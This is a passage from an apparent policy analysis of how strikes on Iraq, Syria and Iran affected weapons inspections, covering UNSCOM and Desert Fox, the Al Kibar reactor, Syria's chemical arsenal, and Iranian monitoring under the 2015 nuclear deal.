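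Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent shortly after the war. In July 1998 an inspector at air force headquarters found a document on how many chemical munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s, and its figures did not match Iraq's declaration. If Iraq had used fewer than it declared, some of the remaining munitions might still exist. Iraqi officials kept the document. The chemical questions that Amorim's panel listed as unresolved in 1999 all concerned Iraq's own records and what it had done with its weapons, not bomb damage.

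### From August to December 1998

Saddam stepped up his efforts to escape inspection and sanctions in October 1997, according to *Operation Desert Fox*, a summary from the Israeli security institute INSS. Iraq demanded that UNSCOM remove its American staff, and UNSCOM refused. A memorandum between Iraq and the UN settled the next confrontation in February 1998, but only for a few months.

On 5 August Iraq suspended disarmament inspections and restricted monitoring. The Security Council replied on 9 September with Resolution 1194, which promised a "comprehensive review" of Iraq's record once it cooperated again. Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq* explains that the plan for the review did not provide for sanctions to end immediately or automatically, so on 31 October Iraq halted all of UNSCOM's work and, in effect, the IAEA's. By its own account to the United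 Nations, UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 11 November, while American and British forces prepared to attack. On 14 November Iraq promised full cooperation. President Bill Clinton called off the strikes at the last moment, and the inspectors returned on 17 November.

The inspectors had four weeks, in which the IAEA carried out 28 inspections at sites it already knew, at first to restore continuity of knowledge, and 11 at new sites together with UNSCOM. It also updated its cameras and made 113 visits to collect environmental samples. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported on 14 December that Iraq had given the "necessary level of cooperation". Evidently, the IAEA could still repair the nuclear record after the earlier interruptions.

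Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, sent in a much harsher report the next day. His staff had asked for 12 sets of documents and received one, which was 64 pages long and did not seem to contain what they were looking for. Iraqi officials interrupted interviews, prevented a team from photographing bombs and refused to let another into a building because it was a Friday. On 9 December inspectors tried to search a headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath party, where they had evidence of banned material, but could not agree terms for entry. Iraq had cleared two other sites before inspectors arrived. Butler cancelled the remaining searches of this kind and concluded that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work.

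Further down, however, the same report states that Iraq cooperated with most of the monitoring inspections. Teams also made unannounced visits to sites Iraq had never declared, and got into all of them except a compound of an Iranian opposition group, which Iraq said it did not control.

In *Letter Dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan (1998) forwarded both reports to the Security Council with three options. The Council could decide that there was no basis yet for the comprehensive review, give Iraq more time, or go ahead with the review anyway to establish what disarmament had achieved since 1991. According to a United Nations (1998) meeting summary, the Council considered these papers on 16 December. The inspectors had already left Iraq that day on Butler's orders, and news of the first strikes arrived during the meeting.

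Expecting a negative verdict from Butler, the United States and Britain ordered the attack on 13 December, two days before he delivered it, according to Arms Control Today. Press reports soon alleged that he had coordinated his findings with the Americans. Butler denied it, saying that his report rested on the work of UNSCOM's experts and "danced to no one's tune". The timing shows that the two governments had discounted the IAEA's assessment before they read it, but it does not by itself show that Butler slanted his conclusions. Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Era Apparently Ended by American and British Bombardment* (1999) lists the positions of 14 Council members that night, nine of whom opposed the use of force.

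### Operation Desert Fox

The attack, Operation Desert Fox, lasted 70 hours. American and British forces fired 415 cruise missiles, flew some 650 sorties and struck 97 of about 100 planned targets. Only 11 were sites in Iraq's weapons industry, and nearly all of those worked on missiles, according to Conversino (2005), in *Operation DESERT FOX*. The rest were 32 air-defence sites, 20 command and communications centres, 18 security facilities, nine Republican Guard headquarters and barracks, six airfields and an oil refinery. Some of these were linked to banned weapons. The airfields, for instance, housed pilotless aircraft that American officials suspected Iraq of adapting to spray chemical or biological agents.

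The planners left out suspected chemical and biological factories because many were dual-use sites where civilians worked, and because hitting a store of agent might have poisoned people nearby. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, also thought bombing such plants was pointless because Iraq could easily set up new ones. The defence secretary, William Cohen, told reporters that a country could make biological weapons in a room the size of the one they were sitting in.

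The strikes did verification more harm than good. They damaged the missile programme, which was comparatively large and visible, but left the UN without inspectors for the chemical and biological programmes, which the bombs had not hit and satellites are bad at detecting. Clinton said afterwards that the United States was ready to strike again on evidence from national technical means. Those could reveal a new missile test stand but were unlikely to reveal a fermenter inside a vaccine plant.

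The strikes damaged Iraq's missile programme. Zinni first estimated that they had set it back one year, then raised his estimate to two when analysts found that the buildings had contained special test equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *1998*, a short history of the operation, says it seriously harmed missile development but describes the effects on other weapons as unclear. But Iraq recovered quickly. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that missile work had accelerated once the inspectors left. Conversino cites its evidence that Iraq was spending heavily on missiles by 1999 and 2000, hiring foreign experts and negotiating with North Korea and Russia for engines and whole missiles.

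### UNSCOM and American intelligence

Inspection records helped American and British planners choose the targets. UNSCOM had noted where in each missile plant Iraq kept the equipment that would be hardest to replace under sanctions, and Conversino writes that the planners benefited from the information UNSCOM had gathered. For a government deciding whether to admit inspectors, this is a more damaging precedent than the unproven allegations linking IAEA data to the 2025 strikes on Iran.

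Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. On 6 January 1999, less than three weeks after the strikes, the Washington Post reported that Annan had convincing evidence that the United States had used the commission to collect its own intelligence, with UNSCOM's willing help. Annan's spokesman replied that Annan had only rumours. In March the Post reported that American technicians, without telling the commission, had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera network to intercept Iraqi military communications.

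Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned as an UNSCOM inspector the previous August, confirmed that the CIA had played a role. In the Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999), the record of a talk he gave that month, he concedes that this information helped Saddam but maintains that the United States had "perverted" UNSCOM's work. He also blames Iraq, whose obstruction forced inspectors to take unusual measures to find what it was hiding. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own and could not have found concealed weapons without help from governments. But that help also let those governments observe the security services that guarded both the weapons and Saddam himself, and Desert Fox then struck those services.

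In October 1998 Clinton had signed a law supporting Saddam's opponents, and he called for a new Iraqi government when he announced the bombing. To Saddam's government, inspections must have looked like part of an effort to overthrow it, whatever UNSCOM intended. That made it harder to believe that better cooperation would ever end sanctions.

### Four years without inspectors

On 21 December 1998 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said that America and Britain had "killed UNSCOM" by firing missiles. Iraq would not discuss any new monitoring until the Security Council lifted sanctions. Former officials later told the Iraq Survey Group that they had been satisfied with the outcome, because they preferred sanctions without inspections to sanctions with them.

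The Council was too divided to compel Iraq to cooperate. France proposed to end the embargo and turn UNSCOM into a long-term monitoring body, while Russia and China called for Butler's removal. The United States insisted on keeping sanctions until inspectors could verify that Iraq had disarmed.

Amorim's panel had to find a way to get inspectors back into Iraq. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, and it recommended combining the unfinished disarmament work with a stronger monitoring system. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (Springer) describes the proposed system as "if anything, more intrusive" than the old one. The panel had found that the less Iraq did to clear up questions about its past, the more access inspectors would need in future. A gap in inspections similarly increases the need for access, because returning inspectors have to check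 what happened while they were away. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, Amorim told the Council in April 1999 that the longer inspections stayed suspended, the harder it would become to carry out its resolutions.

The Council adopted Resolution 1284 in December 1999, a year after the bombing. It replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff worked directly for the UN rather than on loan from governments. It also offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated. China, France and Russia abstained, and Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors. From 2000, however, the IAEA visited Tuwaitha each year under Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement to count the low-grade uranium left there. As in the 1980s, its inspectors could confirm that the declared material was in place but had no right to look anywhere else.

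The prospect of invasion led Iraq to readmit inspectors. On 8 November 2002, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and granted inspectors immediate access to every site, including Saddam's palaces. Inspections resumed on 27 November, almost four years after Butler had withdrawn his teams.

### An arsenal that did not exist

In Iraq, the lack of inspections mainly hid the fact that the country had not revived its weapons programmes, whereas arguments about foreclosure usually concern a programme that revives unseen. An American National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It estimated the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, much of it made within the previous year. American leaders used these judgements to argue for war.

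The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and found no such stockpiles, only scattered old munitions. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM who had also sat on Amorim's panel, led the group when it reported in 2004. The group concluded that Saddam had given up his banned weapons in the 1990s but hoped to make some of them again once sanctions ended. Some commentators then suggested that Desert Fox must have destroyed the weapons. Conversino rejects this because the planners had avoided storage sites and no evidence has emerged that the strikes hit one by accident.

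The US Senate intelligence committee reported in 2004 that American intelligence agencies had relied heavily on UN inspectors until 1998 and had not prepared a replacement. After the inspectors left, the agencies had no human source of their own inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements on Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor information, mistakes in analysis and a failure to explain how much rested on assumption. Analysts knew that Saddam had lied for years and, without new evidence, assumed that he was still hiding something.

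The unfinished accounts made that easy. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had never accounted for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Amorim's panel had listed the same shells as unresolved in 1999. They were a gap in an inventory that inspectors had otherwise largely completed, and the panel did not treat them as proof of a hidden arsenal. By 2003 they were being used as evidence of one, although nobody had been able to revisit the question in the meantime.

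Bombing was only one cause of this error, and later inspections did not stop the United States and Britain from invading. UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. UNMOVIC also discovered that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and it had overseen the destruction of about 70 of them by the time it had to leave. Within four months, inspectors had reached a roughly accurate picture, including the one area in which Iraq had broken the rules. If inspectors had been in Iraq throughout, the false estimate would have been much harder to write, though a government intent on removing Saddam might have found other grounds for war.

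### Whether Iraq had already ended inspection

Defenders of Desert Fox argue that Saddam, not the bombing, ended effective inspection. They are largely right about the disarmament work. Iraq had withheld documents since 1991, emptied buildings before searches and suspended cooperation twice within three months. Amorim's panel heard that the investigation of past weapons had perhaps reached a "point of impasse" and had been producing less and less in recent years. Ritter thought inspection had begun to collapse earlier, when the Security Council stopped backing UNSCOM against Iraqi obstruction.

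Monitoring was in better condition. On 15 December 1998 the cameras were running, most visits were going ahead, and the IAEA had no serious complaint. This was the part of the system that would have detected Iraq rebuilding its weapons programmes, and it stopped the next day, when the inspectors left to escape the bombing. Butler worried that Iraq's new restrictions would weaken monitoring over time, but even weakened monitoring would have given the agencies regular reports from inside Iraqi factories. They had no such reports from 1999 to 2002.

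Monitoring might not have lasted even without the strikes. Iraq had shut it down as recently as October 1998 and wanted an end to sanctions that the United States was unwilling to grant, so another halt in 1999 was likely. The two sides could perhaps have settled on something like the French plan, which offered relief from the embargo in exchange for monitoring. Iraq rejected that plan after the strikes, and we can't know whether it would have accepted it before them. The bombing ended a system that still partly worked but had an uncertain future. It also meant that the threat of an attack, the easiest way to restore monitoring, was no longer available.

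In November 1998 the threat of attack had brought the inspectors back within six days. The attack came a month later, in the air strikes of Desert Fox, and Saddam found that he could tolerate it. He did not readmit inspectors until 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. The Iraq Survey Group found that even then he expected nothing worse than air strikes like those of Desert Fox.

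## Syria: a bombed reactor and a declared chemical arsenal

Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria built a secret nuclear reactor and kept a large chemical arsenal, and other countries used or threatened force against both. In September 2007 Israel bombed the reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, before anyone had told the IAEA that it existed. Inspectors visited the ruins once, in June 2008, and did not return for 18 years. In 2013 the United States threatened air strikes over the chemical weapons. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under inspection. Air strikes on targets linked to chemical weapons followed in 2017, 2018 and 2024, and the OPCW continued to work in Syria after each.

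### The strike on Al Kibar

American officials believed that Syria had begun building the reactor around 2001 with North Korean help. Syria belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its one declared reactor, a miniature research reactor in Damascus, but they did not know about the one beside the Euphrates. Even Israel, a neighbour with good intelligence, identified it only in early 2007, about six years after the estimated start of construction.

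The reactor used gas for cooling and graphite to slow neutrons, according to information that later reached the Agency. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) records that it was not yet running and held no nuclear material. North Korea had made plutonium for its bombs in a reactor of the same type at Yongbyon. These reactors run on natural uranium, so Syria would not have needed to enrich any, but it would have needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel.

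Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. The Washington Institute says that within days Syria demolished what was left, bulldozed the site and put up a new building over the rubble. The IAEA (2011) reported that by the end of October, large-scale clearing and levelling had removed or hidden the debris. Israel did not admit the raid until 2018, and Syria maintained that the building had been an ordinary military one. The United States had known about the reactor before the raid, but American officials did not brief Congress and the press until 24 April 2008, more than seven months later.

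Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, objected the next day. He deplored the failure to give the Agency this information in time for it to establish the facts, and he described Israel's use of force as "undermining the due process of verification". A government that suspects a hidden reactor can give its evidence to the Agency, which then asks to see the building and reports to its Board, but the building at Al Kibar was gone by the time the Agency received the evidence.

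### A single visit

According to the IAEA (2008), the Agency asked on 2 May 2008 to inspect Al Kibar and three other places that some member states had linked to it. Syria refused access to the other three but admitted inspectors to Al Kibar, where they took environmental samples on 23 June. Syria then suspended cooperation, saying it was waiting for the results.

The samples contained many particles of chemically processed natural uranium, which could not have come from the local soil. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs. The uranium in some armour-piercing munitions is depleted, meaning it has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. In its August 2009 report, the IAEA gave Syria's explanation a "low probability".

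To test it, the Agency asked for access to the debris, any equipment Syria had salvaged and Syria's own findings about the bombs (IAEA, 2009). Syria eventually replied that it had disposed of the debris. Inspectors therefore had to rely on the particles, satellite pictures, photographs taken before the raid and evidence of what Syria had been buying abroad.

The Agency concluded from this in May 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. By then Syria had refused to engage with the substance of the inquiry for almost three years, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. In June the Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and referred it to the UN Security Council, which took no action. The Board's resolution (IAEA 2011) endorsed the conclusion about the reactor "notwithstanding the loss of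 information". The Agency could not say what the three other sites had been for.

The Arms Control Association attributes the Agency's difficulties to both the bombing and Syria's bulldozing of the site. The bulldozing probably did more harm, because inspectors can learn a good deal from a bombed reactor's graphite, steel and concrete if the owner leaves them where they fell. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current director general, said in September 2026 that Syria had "very possibly" set off explosions of its own at the site to hinder an investigation (Zappei and Colborne 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). Israel's attack gave Syria a reason to clear the site, and Syria had time to do so because Israel and the United States stayed silent for so long.

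### Whether inspection could have come first

George W. Bush, then the American president, wrote in his memoirs that he had favoured exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision, with military action in reserve. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, rejected the idea and ordered the raid.

Syria would probably have stalled. The Agency's strongest tool in such a case is a special inspection, which it may demand at undeclared sites, but it never demanded one in Syria, even after 2008. Israel also had a serious argument for striking before Syria loaded fuel and started the nearly finished reactor, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates.

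But Syria could not have moved a reactor, and satellites could have detected any attempt to dismantle it. If the United States had published its photographs while the building still stood, Assad would have had to admit inspectors, refuse them publicly or dismantle the reactor under observation. In each case the Agency would have known more than it did in 2011. Publishing the photographs would have been better for verification than the raid, though less certain to stop the reactor.

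Inspectors had not visited Al Kibar before Israel bombed it, so the strike, unlike the one on Osirak, did not destroy a baseline or interrupt continuity of knowledge. It prevented a possible inspection, which is a smaller loss than ending one under way.

The raid also seems to have ended the project. No evidence has emerged that Syria began a second reactor, whereas Iraq greatly expanded its secret programme after 1981. The comparison is imperfect because Syria depended on North Korea for the design and was in a civil war from 2011. The jihadist group Islamic State overran the area in 2014, and Israeli officials have since argued that without the raid it might have captured a reactor.

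### Seventy-three tonnes of uranium

In March 2024, before it fell, Assad's government agreed to a process for settling the IAEA's outstanding questions about Syria's nuclear activities. Inspectors took samples at two of the three related places in June and at the third in October. Samples from one of the three contained a large number of processed uranium particles, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). Some of the particles were consistent with converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making reactor fuel.

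Assad fled in December 2024. His successor, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised Grossi full transparency in June 2025, and the next day inspectors took more samples at the place where they had found the particles. Syria made a larger disclosure on 17 July 2026, when it wrote to the Agency about a site it had never declared and invited inspectors to examine it. Grossi went there in August. He said his team had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

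The inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026), which draws on the Agency's confidential account. The similar reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so Syria seems to have had roughly enough for a first core. The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity, so both the Israeli raid and the Agency's inquiry had missed more than seven significant quantities. No one could have made a bomb directly from this uranium, and Syria no longer had a reactor to put it in, but the uranium had been outside safeguards for at least 18 years.

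The Agency also listed a plant where Syria had made the fuel. At Al Kibar, Syrian excavators uncovered cooling equipment that the inspectors judged consistent with a reactor. The inspectors could still identify it almost 19 years after the raid, which supports the view that Syria's refusal of access delayed the inquiry more than the bombing did.

Israel may have known about the uranium store for some time. Israeli officials told the news site Axios that after Assad fell, Israel bombed the entrances to "Site 99", where his government had kept material from the reactor project, and later threatened to strike it again. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that Israel detected movement near the site in the summer of 2026 and suspected Syria of trying to reach the material. The United States asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA, which reached an agreement with Syria. Ynet's *73 tons of uranium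 revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* suggests that Site 99 and the newly disclosed store may be the same place, but the IAEA has not confirmed this.

If the two sites are the same, the episode illustrates the limits of intelligence without inspectors. An American official had described the contents as yellowcake and leftovers from Al Kibar, but the inspectors found mostly finished fuel rods. They also installed cameras, so the Agency can now tell whether movement at the site involves removing uranium. Israel's earlier strike had only made the store harder for both Syria and inspectors to enter.

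The Board terminated its 2011 finding by consensus on 9 September 2026 (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). The Agency considers its questions resolved, although the excavation continues and the Agency was still waiting for some sample results at the start of September. Others are less satisfied. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, pointed out that the full extent of the reactor and reprocessing project, and of North Korea's part in it, remains unknown. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA director of inspections, saw no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and suggested that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea. Britain told the Board that it supported closing the case, but asked where the uranium had come from and urged Syria to adopt an Additional Protocol (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

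### The threat of 2013

Syria's government acknowledged in 2012, during the civil war, that it had chemical weapons. It had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it had no obligation under the treaty to accept inspections. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, an area of suburbs and farmland outside Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. President Barack Obama prepared to strike Syria, then asked Congress for approval.

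On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea within hours. Syria acceded to the Convention on 14 September, the day Kerry and his Russian counterpart agreed a timetable, and the Security Council made the plan binding two weeks later. Inspectors arrived on 1 October. By the end of that month Syria had put its declared production and mixing equipment out of use. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, and other states destroyed them on land and aboard an American ship.

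The 2013 deal did more for verification than any strike in Iraq or Syria had done. It gave inspectors a legal right of entry, a declaration to check and stocks they could weigh before removal. Bombing the stores could have released the chemical agent or allowed an armed group to seize it. The deal is also the strongest precedent for the idea that a threat of force can secure inspections, an idea that has reappeared in proposals about AI data centres.

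It is less clear that the threat produced the deal. Assad told Russian television that he was acting at Russia's request and that American threats had not influenced him. He had an obvious motive for saying so, but the threat had weakened by then. The British parliament had voted against taking part, and Congress looked likely to refuse too. Russia also had reasons to spare Syria a strike and to present itself as a peacemaker. Assad probably feared an attack enough to want a way out, and Russia found him one he could accept. He kept power and his conventional forces, and lost weapons that had become a liability. Obama could offer these terms because he had not yet attacked. The threat against Iraq in November 1998 had worked in the same way.

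### What Syria left out

The inspectors destroyed what Syria had declared, but the declaration was incomplete. An OPCW team began examining it in 2014 and found gaps, including traces of agents that Syria denied having made into weapons. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that the team has raised 26 issues since then and resolved seven. The other 19 may involve substantial quantities of agents and munitions. OPCW investigators also found that Assad's forces had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the Convention.

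Inspectors could confirm that 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had left Syria, but not that Syria's declaration was complete. A threat can make a government declare weapons, but it also gives the government a reason to declare only enough to end the threat. By the time the OPCW asked about gaps in the declaration, Obama's threat had lapsed and would have been hard to revive over a discrepancy in laboratory samples.

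### The strikes of April 2017 and April 2018

On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the air base from which it believed the attack had been launched. American planners avoided a building where they suspected Syria stored sarin, for fear of releasing it. The strike was meant to punish Syria for using chemical weapons and did not attempt to disarm it. In October, investigators from a joint UN-OPCW body were able to visit the base, though they took no samples there.

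The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism lost its mandate in November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. It had blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack only weeks earlier, which explains the veto better than the US missile strike that April does. In 2018 the OPCW's members set up their own team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and Syria refused to deal with it.

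The second strike followed an attack on the town of Douma. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three targets, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre in Damascus. The Pentagon described Barzah as a centre for developing and testing chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors had been there twice in 2017, under a decision that required regular inspections of it and another research centre, Jamrayah. On the most recent visit, in November, they saw nothing inconsistent with the Convention.

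Both accounts may be true, since inspectors can report only on the rooms they enter and the samples they take, and a laboratory can stop work before they arrive. But Barzah was an awkward example for other governments under inspection, because Syria had let inspectors in, they had found no violation, and three nuclear powers destroyed the site five months later.

Syria nevertheless let the OPCW back in. A team sent to investigate the Douma attack was arriving in Damascus on the day of the strike, and it reached Douma a week later, after security delays. In November 2018 inspectors returned to Barzah, where they detected a chemical that the Convention restricts because of its links to nerve agents. Syria's explanations did not satisfy the OPCW, which kept the matter open. Inspectors obtained some of their most useful evidence about Barzah after the missiles hit it.

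Access did get worse later. From 2021 Syria refused a visa to one of the experts examining its declaration, which held up the talks for long periods. The dispute began around the time the Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons. The suspension came three years after the Barzah strike and is a more likely cause of the dispute than the strike.

### December 2024 and the search for remnants

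Israel struck hundreds of military targets in the days after Assad fled on 8 December 2024. Its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the targets included remaining chemical weapons, which Israel wanted to keep from extremists. Journalists who went to Barzah found a research building in ruins.

Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, told member states on 12 December that he did not yet know whether the strikes had hit sites linked to chemical weapons. He warned that they could contaminate the surroundings and destroy evidence investigators would need to establish who had used such weapons. The risk was serious because the strikes came in the week when inspectors might have gained the records and access they had spent ten years requesting from Assad's government.

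Israel's fear was reasonable too. Guards had abandoned many bases, and nobody could say what would happen to any munitions stored there. But after a strike, inspectors may be unable to establish whether a site ever held munitions, and may have to leave the case unresolved. No one knows how much evidence the strikes destroyed. In January 2026 Syria's delegate to the Security Council listed "external attacks on suspected sites" among the obstacles his government had inherited, along with mines and secrecy, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

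The strikes did not stop the new government from cooperating. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and by the end of the year OPCW teams had deployed eight times and visited 23 sites. The organisation has kept staff in Syria since November 2025. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that it intends to visit.

In May 2026 OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with equipment and documents. Syria's representative put the number of munitions at more than 70 and also mentioned ingredients for sarin. In June Syria amended its declaration to add another production facility. The OPCW's members restored its voting rights in July, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, none of them filled,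 the first such destruction since 2014.

Russia still disputes the findings against Assad's government. Its ambassador accused the OPCW of dragging out the case, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). But the bombs and rockets found in May are strong evidence that the inspectors were right to doubt the original declaration. At a conference in November 2026, the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said that a team had identified more equipment probably linked to chemical weapons. Syria's emergencies minister told the same conference that the country had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW praises Damascus's role in disposing of the legacy of Assad's programme* (2026).

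### Why Assad admitted one set of inspectors and refused the other

Assad had little to gain from letting the IAEA back into Al Kibar. He had denied that the reactor existed, so inspectors could only confirm that he had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, had spared him an attack in 2013, and Russia could defend him in the Security Council as long as he appeared to cooperate. Expelling the OPCW would have ended that protection. Iraq had made a similar calculation after Osirak, judging that it would gain more by appearing to cooperate with inspectors than by expelling them.

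The scale of the strikes also mattered. The 2018 attack lasted one night and left Assad's government secure, whereas Desert Fox had hit the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. The declared chemicals had also left Syria by 2014, so the missiles could not scatter a stock that inspectors still had to count. But the strikes did not disarm Syria. Many of the munitions found in 2026 had presumably been there all along. Israel's raid on Al Kibar did disable its target, a single building that contained most of the evidence about the programme. Nobody attempted a strike on that scale against the chemical programme while Assad was in power, so it is impossible to say whether the OPCW's access would have survived one.

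The new government reopened the nuclear and chemical files because it had no crimes of its own to hide and wanted to end Syria's isolation. Syrian rebels had brought it to power, which none of the strikes on weapons sites had been intended to do. The new government could give inspectors access more easily than it could tell them what had happened. In 2025 Syrian officials told the IAEA that they had no information to explain the uranium particles. When American officials later raised Site 99 with them, the Syrians said they had not known it contained nuclear material.

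## Iran, 2020 to 2022: sabotage and the removal of inspectors' cameras

In 2020 and 2021, saboteurs hit Iran's Natanz enrichment site twice and a centrifuge workshop at Karaj once, and assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran blamed Israel. IAEA inspectors kept working in the country, but Iran withdrew most of the extra access it had granted them under the 2015 nuclear deal, and in June 2022 it made them remove 27 cameras. As a result, the IAEA no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has built. The sabotage destroyed part of the record of centrifuge production, but most of the loss followed from American sanctions and a censure vote by the IAEA's Board.

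### What the 2015 deal let inspectors see

The deal between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Iran also accepted checks that went well beyond ordinary safeguards. It applied the Additional Protocol and gave inspectors daily access to the Natanz enrichment halls on request. Instruments on the pipes there measured enrichment continuously. If the Agency suspected an undeclared site, the deal allowed at most 24 days between a request for access and a remedy.

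Ordinary safeguards track uranium, but the deal also let inspectors track the machines that enrich it. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor tube, and some designs join several tubes with flexible sections called bellows. Under the deal's technical annex (the European External Action Service's *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*), Iran had to give inspectors an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, which they could count and number. It also had to declare the equipment that made these parts and let the Agency monitor it continuously. These measures were to last 20 years. For 25 years, inspectors would also track uranium ore concentrate, which Iraq had stockpiled in secret. This gave inspectors a chance of noticing if centrifuges or uranium went missing.

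In 2018 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said inspectors spent 3,000 days a year in Iran and had placed about 2,000 seals there. About half of the surveillance images the agency collected worldwide came from Iran.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Amano confirmed the next day that Iran was keeping its commitments, according to Scoop's *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’*. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded them in steps. It built up a larger stock of uranium, enriched it to 5 per cent instead of 3.67, and restarted enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow. In January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran dropped the remaining limits on its operations but promised to keep cooperating with inspectors.

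Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) dates the gradual restriction of access to the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) puts the change later, reporting that the Agency monitored the deal on the agreed terms until February 2021. Until then, Iran had broken the deal's limits mostly where inspectors could see it.

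### The law of December 2020

An explosion damaged the Natanz site in July 2020, but monitoring under the deal continued for another seven months. The killing of Fakhrizadeh on 27 November seems at first to have had a much larger effect. Within days parliament passed a law to end the extra inspections. *Iran Moves to Increase Uranium Enrichment and Bar Nuclear Inspectors* (Fassihi and Sanger, 2020) described the law as a response to the killing.

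Fakhrizadeh's killing explains how quickly the law passed better than it explains the law's content. Parliament had already approved an urgent motion on the bill on 2 November, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported. After the killing, it gave the bill the highest priority and passed it by 232 votes to 14. The text, which the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC translated in *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, does not mention Fakhrizadeh or the explosion at Natanz. It ordered the government to stop, after two months, any inspections beyond those the safeguards agreement required, unless the other parties restored Iran's banking relations and oil trade. President Hassan Rouhani called the law damaging for diplomacy, but officials who refused to carry it out faced criminal penalties.

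In a note published in the IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran named the American withdrawal and sanctions as the root causes of its measures, listed the killing and the sabotage at Natanz as further grievances, and promised to reverse the measures if the other parties lifted sanctions. Iran had a legal reason to put sanctions first, because the deal allowed it to suspend its commitments if others broke theirs. The motion of 2 November is better evidence, because it shows that the plan predated the killing. But the plan came after the July explosion, and the law required new centrifuge sites to meet the standards of Iran's Passive Defence Organisation, which works to protect facilities from attack. Parliament was evidently thinking about sabotage as well as sanctions.

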